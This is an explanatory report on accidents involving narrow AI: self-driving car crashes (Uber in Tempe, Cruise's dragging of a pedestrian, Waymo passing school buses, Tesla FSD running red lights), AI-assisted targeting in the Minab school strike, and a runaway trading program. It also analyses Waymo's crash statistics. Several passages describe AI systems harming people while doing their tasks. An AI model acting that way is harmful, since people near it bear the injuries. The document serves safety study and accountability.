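# Accidents from narrow AI in self-driving cars, military decision support and algorithmic trading

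## What is an accident caused by narrow AI, and why compare cars, targeting and trading?

Narrow AI is software that performs one kind of task, such as driving a car or executing trades, whether people wrote its rules by hand or the software learned them from data. It has played a part in serious accidents on the roads, in war and in finance. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* in Hindustan Times, two American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 after planners had used AI software to prepare the strikes, and a UN mission put the dead at more than 150. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because incorrectly installed trading software kept sending unintended orders.

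An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user of a system intended. A definition of AI should cover more than machine learning so that it includes Knight's program, which had learned nothing from data. That program did its damage through speed and volume, and a learned model can do the same. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, with contributions from market practitioners, also attributes the risk to the scope and complexity of a task rather than to the technique.

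### Accident, misuse and structural harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish accidents from misuse and structural risk. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accidents happen when systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, and their standard example is a car that collides because its software misreads the surroundings. Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's incentives and the pressures on them, which can lead to harm without any misuse or malfunction. Their example is the European railway timetable of 1914. Some historians believe its interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause a war.

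Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents by how the system behaves. Defining them by what people intended covers more cases, which matters for the Minab strike. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System that planners were using, says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and Hindustan Times reported no evidence that the software was at fault. A definition that required a malfunction might therefore exclude the strike. The safety engineering paper *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that accidents also happen when every component works but the components interact unsafely.

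Accidents are also distinct from misuse, such as a trader flooding a market with fake offers to move the price or a saboteur tampering with a car's sensors. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* uses the word "misuse" more broadly, to include drivers who rely on a car's software in ways its maker did not intend. Those drivers mean no harm, so their crashes are accidents.

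Calling something an accident does not clear anyone of blame. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. The UN mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. Such a finding does not require that anyone wanted to hit a school.

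Structural pressure often causes accidents, so the two categories overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace the Uber death partly to engineers who had switched off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They argue that hiring better engineers would not have been enough, and that regulation and legal liability must also change the incentives.

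### What the three kinds of system do

An automated driving system does all of the driving within stated conditions, and no human has to watch it. Its sensors (typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that detects and classifies objects around the car. The software then predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds and plans the car's path and speed. This cycle repeats many times a second. An early error affects the later steps, so if the software labels a cyclist as a fixed object, its prediction and plan will also be wrong. The NTSB found that road tests expose weaknesses particularly in detecting hazards and in predicting how people and vehicles will move.

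Driver assistance is software that steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the human is driving, even when the software steers and brakes. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the complete driving task. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, at Level 4 the system needs no driver within limited areas, and at Level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

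*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) gives Waymo's robotaxis as the current example of Level 4. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including roads, weather and speeds. Some companies employ remote assistance staff, who advise driverless cars from a distance without steering them. Statistics on such cars count rider-only miles, the miles a car covers with no human driver on board.

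The military software at issue is usually a decision-support system, which analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who then decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the chain from intelligence to strike into four phases, in which commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose weapons, forces attack, and analysts assess the damage. Armed forces reportedly already use AI in the second phase to nominate and rank targets, for example by flagging a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects. In the later phases, AI can help track a target and judge the effect of an attack. Using AI to set goals is still mostly an aspiration.

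An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter can attack without further human action. The same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so the risk depends heavily on whether that person has the time and information to object. The American Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In manual mode an operator decides whether to fire, and in automatic mode the system fires on its own.

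A trading algorithm places orders to buy and sell on an exchange. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of the standing offers at each price. Many of those offers come from market makers, firms that are willing both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices. Their offers supply liquidity, the ease of buying or selling a large amount without moving the price much.

Suppose an order book holds offers to buy 500 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.90. A program that sells 2,000 shares at once uses up all three and pushes the price down by 1%. If the market makers have withdrawn and the best remaining offer is $9.00, the same order pushes the price down by 10%. Exchanges guard against such falls with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. A firm can guard against its own software with a kill switch, which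 cancels a program's orders and blocks new ones.

AI usually plays a small part in algorithmic trading. According to FMSB, firms most often use it in modules that forecast prices, volumes or liquidity and pass the forecasts to conventional software, which does the trading. Some firms also use it to choose the exchange for each order.

### Why such accidents are hard to prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of technological accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes two properties that together make some accidents inevitable. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly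 changes the rest. In a system with both, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone can step in.

Financial markets are tightly coupled, because every sale moves a price to which other programs react. Cars on a street affect one another much less, and a crash in Phoenix does not set off another in San Francisco. Targeting chains become more tightly coupled as their pace increases. An analyst may have a day to query each target, but that slack disappears when commanders want hundreds of targets by morning.

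In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow limited the term "normal accident" to accidents in systems where everyone tries hard to be safe but failures still combine. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he attributed to management. The Uber crash doesn't qualify either, because engineers had disabled a safeguard.

Perrow concluded that some systems with catastrophic potential should not exist, because extra safeguards add complexity and so can produce new kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues give an example that supports him: at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that builders had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, the addition of backups. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system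 or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake. A circuit breaker loosens coupling in a market in a similar way. These changes usually sacrifice some speed or efficiency, which in trading and in war is often the reason for automating.

Human supervisors are an unreliable fallback for the problems that automation cannot handle, for reasons the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including emergencies, while the supervisor's skills fade without practice. Even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour, and someone who takes over suddenly does not know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted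 that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find this out. She was writing about factories and flight decks, but the NTSB has since found the same complacency in the safety drivers who monitor experimental cars.

Supervisors also trust machines too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's output, or failing to act without its prompt, when the evidence should have led the person to do otherwise. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is correct or known to be reliable. One person can be prone to both. Bainbridge cites a 1972 study by H. W. Sinaiko in which people left most of an assignment task to the computer when the load was light and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy.

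Several safeguards are better than one only if they do not all fail together. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing. Two officers who check a target against the same outdated database are no better than one at catching its errors. A fleet of cars running identical software can make the same mistake in every city. FMSB describes a trading design that avoids this problem by placing limits on price and order size outside the AI, so that they apply whatever the model outputs.

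Safety assurance is the testing, analysis, controls and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Developers may set this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless taxi, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on certain streets in dry weather. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, each with its own test results. The safety case applies only to the stated use, so it no longer holds if that use changes.

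### How the three fields differ

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) treat cars, financial markets and weapons as parts of one problem, arguing that machine learning is fragile wherever people use it. However, the conditions for catching a failure differ greatly across the three.

| | Driverless cars | AI-supported targeting | Algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a human to intervene | Seconds or less | Minutes to days before launch, less at high tempo | Almost none for a single order; minutes for a runaway program |
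| Accident data | Most plentiful, with mandatory crash reports in the US | Scarce and largely secret | Detailed order records, but few public accounts of failures inside firms |
| Adversary | Rarely | Always | Rivals who profit from errors, and some manipulators |
| Who investigates (US) | NTSB and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator | Mainly the armed forces themselves, sometimes a UN mission | Market regulators and exchanges |
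| Can the operation halt? | Yes, but a stopped car can itself be a hazard | Usually before launch, seldom after | Yes, though the firm keeps whatever it has bought or sold |

The last row follows a distinction made by Bainbridge. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead, and a car in fast traffic is more like the aircraft. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If no such response exists and failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

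Even the best data are incomplete. The NTSB found that Ford had no mechanism for learning of certain crashes involving its driver-assistance software, so the federal crash database is missing some of them. The record for targeting is much worse. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation of Minab, so the public account rests partly on officials who spoke to reporters, as *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) shows.

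### Why "narrow" is becoming a less exact word

General-purpose language models now do part of the work inside specialised software. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude was part of the Maven system and reportedly ranked targets. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a news account of the preliminary American inquiry, describes Claude as working with Maven but not directly creating targets. Both accounts can be true, since a model can rank targets without creating them. Ranking still has influence because, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, software that sets priorities affects which potential targets a user looks at in the first place.

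The change has not gone as far in trading. As of February 2026, FMSB did not believe firms were using generative AI, which produces text and other content, to trade directly. Firms were exploring language tools that draft research reports or turn clients' chat messages into trade tickets. A wrong ticket can still become a wrong order if nobody checks it.

The definition of narrow AI still covers a language model that an army or a bank confines to one job, but the model's safety is harder to assure. Blanchard and Bruun list among the known limits of AI its tendency to fail in tasks and settings its developers did not design it for, and the developers of a general model did not design it specifically for target lists or trade tickets.

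## How do self-driving cars come to crash or break traffic law?

Automated cars record their speed, sensor readings and planned movements, so investigators can reconstruct some accidents almost second by second. In the two best-documented cases, Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco, investigators found no broken part, and the software worked as designed in a situation its designers had not prepared it for.

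### A pedestrian the software could not classify: Uber in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 the Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph along a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was crossing away from any crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The final report on the crash, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

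| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
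| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its category, such as a vehicle in a lane probably continuing along that lane. But each time the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the neighbouring lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

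A correct prediction would have left time to stop. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and required it to increase braking gradually. A car at 44.8 mph needs roughly 140 feet to stop within those limits.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time, and the software's design also prevented it from braking hard to slow down. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision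 completely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

The operator looked down towards her phone six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left and braked only after the collision. In the last three minutes she had glanced down 23 times. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road without consequence. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Bainbridge described why people in her position find it hard to stay alert.

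The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators' complacency. Uber had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, so avoiding a crash depended almost entirely on one operator, whose attention Uber did little to check. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's systems available again.

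### Moving off after a collision: Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit and then dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman reconstructs the timeline from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, beginning with the car waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan.

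The Cruise car and the Nissan set off when the light turned green. The woman stepped into the far crosswalk against her signal 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and she crossed its lane first. A learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in it. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow for pedestrians in a crosswalk. The woman then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.

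The impact threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after many minor collisions, since a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. In this case, the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one, so it selected the pull-over response.

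Koopman traces that mistake to tracking. The software classified the impact using tracking data from just beforehand, but it had tracked the woman only intermittently since the Nissan hit her, and she was so close to the car that its body partly hid her from the lidar. The manoeuvre meant to make the car safe therefore relied on the same faulty tracking that had delayed the braking, a common-cause failure. A map error also contributed. According to Cruise, the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move over.

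Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, too late to help because the car was already pulling over. It stopped because a wheel spun against the woman's body and the software detected a loss of traction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a person should not move again until someone has checked remotely and given approval.

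Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is more contested. Cruise called the impact unavoidable, and some of its staff said that expecting the software to track her through the impact was an "insane hypothetical". But an engineering analysis Cruise commissioned found that the car would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Few human drivers react within a fraction of a second, so a person might well have hit her too. The dragging is much harder to excuse, because the same analysis concluded that an alert human would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate.

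Cruise then made things worse in its dealings with regulators. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) released. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, sometimes over a poor connection, but never mentioned it aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

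Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to have exposed the fault earlier. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on: Waymo in Austin

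Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In 2025 Waymo's cars often stopped but did not stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo also mentions features that keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, so a routine for clearing the way may have overridden the requirement to wait.

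Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo robotaxis illegally passing the buses while they were stopped. By November 2025 the school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, and it asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, and Waymo refused. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that five violations in November came after Waymo had updated its software to solve the problem.

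On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient. On 19 December, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin's count of illegal school bus passes had reached 23 by late January.

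On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus after a remote assistance agent gave it a wrong answer. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

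The software had done the right thing, but the human agent acting as its fallback gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car for a minute, while the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was picking up children. A design could allow for this difference in harm by requiring a second check before a car moves, or by keeping the car still while its own sensors detect the flashing lights.

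Five human drivers passed the same bus, which complicates comparing Waymo's cars with people. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* puts their record at perhaps ten times worse. Both claims are hard to check because a comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encounters. Even the usual figure for human violations, 42 million a year nationwide, comes from surveys.

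Koopman also asked whether the behaviour was old or new. If an update had introduced it, miles driven on earlier software would be weak evidence of how the current version treats buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the behaviour. But Atlanta's schools count their nine violations from May 2025, so some of them may have happened before the faulty release.

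The repeat incidents led NHTSA to open an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says most of the incidents came after Waymo declared the fix complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That may mean a later update worked, although the period includes the summer holidays.

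### A child steps out: Waymo in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five vehicles were queuing at a junction, and the girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the car ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Remote staff called the emergency services.

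Waymo said the car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of the same car at 14 mph.

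The comparison, however, starts when the girl appears and assumes that the human driver was approaching at the same speed. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school, with children and a crossing guard nearby. By Waymo's figures, a car approaching slightly slower, at 15 mph, would have stopped before reaching her with the same braking over the same distance. NHTSA is therefore examining how the cars are supposed to behave near schools at such times, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

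Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He pointed out that many human drivers speed in school zones, whereas Waymo's cars follow the limit, and that a faster impact would have been much worse. He also said Waymo had not been very open with its data in recent months. Waymo's model is probably fairly accurate about the last second before impact, but it doesn't cover whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there.

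### When the driver is the safeguard: Tesla

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also responds to traffic lights and changes lanes. Tesla says both require a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. These drivers have to supervise the car, as Uber's operator in Tempe did, but they haven't had the operator's training.

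FSD itself makes errors that the driver has to catch quickly. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to a Xinhua dispatch in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. A driver who expects the car to stop may have only a second or two to notice that it is not slowing.

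A second investigation concerns poor visibility, in which FSD may fail to detect a problem or warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved this inquiry, which covers 3.2 million cars, to the stage that usually precedes a decision on a recall. According to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese report, the agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's software relies on cameras, and fog or glare that blinds a camera also makes it harder for the driver to see, so even a fully awake driver is a weak backup in these conditions.

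Some drivers appear to fall asleep at the wheel. The Turkish news report *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* describes a letter from the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi to the transport secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026, although Tesla had recalled about two million cars in 2023 to make Autopilot better at holding drivers' attention. The videos can't show how common the behaviour is, but they show that drivers can still get past the monitoring. Soha reports that some drivers cover the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wear sunglasses to defeat the eye tracking.

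Krishnamoorthi also objected that when some Teslas detect drowsiness, they display a message telling the driver to pay attention while using FSD. He fears that tired people will take it as advice to switch the system on. Tesla has begun removing the human supervisor from its robotaxis, which eliminates the attention problem but not the software's own errors. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that these taxis, about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones.

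### Software fixes and repeated failures

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. For a driverless fleet, the fix is usually new software, and the cars can stay in service. While engineers work on a permanent fix, the company can narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive themselves. Waymo did this in spring 2026 by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps, after finding that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

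Temporary limits on where self-driving cars can go can also fail. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* that eight Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo then restricted where its cars could go, but three more entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. California barred the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars as a result. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a second recall, announced at the same time, that also covered all of them.

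The second recall followed a crash in May, which Tiền Phong also describes. A Waymo car correctly stopped at the hand signal of a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When they had gone, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had not retained the order to stop while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had made a similar mistake in Tempe eight years earlier, when it discarded the data it had on the pedestrian each time it changed her label. Uber corrected the mistake only in its own cars.

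Companies can learn from one another's accidents through NTSB reports, but the board cannot compel anyone to act. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB urged NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. Koopman lists both among the recommendations where the NTSB rated NHTSA's response unacceptable. The NTSB will also be unable to enforce any recommendations in its final report on the Austin buses, which Koopman expects 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

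Most of these failures began in a situation that the software rarely encounters, and the fallback then failed too. Riggs argues that a fleet learns as it grows and should not repeat an error once the company has patched it. A patch does reach every car, but the Austin bus violations show that it can leave part of the fault in place. Koopman notes that only 2% of the human drivers caught by the city's bus cameras offend again. That rate is not directly comparable with the fleet's, because a fleet that encounters thousands of buses a week has far more chances to repeat a mistake than one driver has. But an incomplete fix also leaves the same fault in every car.

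## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers, and how sure can we be?

Accident reports show how driverless cars can fail, but not whether they fail more often than human drivers. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have roughly a fifth as many injury crashes per mile on city streets as the average human driver. There is still too little evidence to determine whether they also have fewer fatal crashes, and no other operator has published enough for outsiders to judge its record.

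### What Waymo reports

Waymo's public page, *Waymo Safety Impact*, compares its cars' crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For the first three outcomes below, the expected and actual counts follow from the percentage and the number of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes.

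| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash that injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Crash that injured a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo's safety gain over human drivers depends heavily on the kind of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 for human drivers, so these make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

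### Where the crash counts come from

Since 2021 a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. They must report any crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury. Until 2025 they also had to report trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect that year moved the property-damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, who in most states need only report crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage. These details come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund.

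Raw totals from this system are easy to misread. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, mainly because it had many more cars on the road. Of the 186 it had reported by early October 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped, and about 80% caused no apparent injury. The newspaper also found that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall is probably due to the amendment, which means companies no longer have to report many minor scrapes.

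NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, or how many of those miles had a human on board, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that the other companies did not. The order also requires only the worst injury in each crash, so the data do not show how many people were hurt. NHTSA designed the system mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers it inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

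### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. It then weights the human crash rate by location, because crashes are more common in dense districts. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time downtown than the average driver does, the benchmark gives downtown crashes more weight.

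NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for them. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. If the recorded crashes are 68% of the true number, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. This probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those comparisons.

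The comparison must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company's record includes every crash involving one of its cars. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's record with the first figure would make the fleet look far worse than it is.

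Both the Waymo count and the human benchmark include crashes regardless of fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, just as the same crash would count against the human benchmark. The count uses the worst injury to anyone in the crash, including people in other vehicles. This avoids arguments over blame, but the figures don't show who caused the harm.

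### Outside checks on the figures

IIHS did its own count for 2021 to 2024 and found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, after removing duplicate records and incidents that were not really crashes. It judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. A crash with an airbag deployment counted as reportable, while one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene did not.

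Of the crashes that passed, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than theirs, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own estimate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo drove few miles there.

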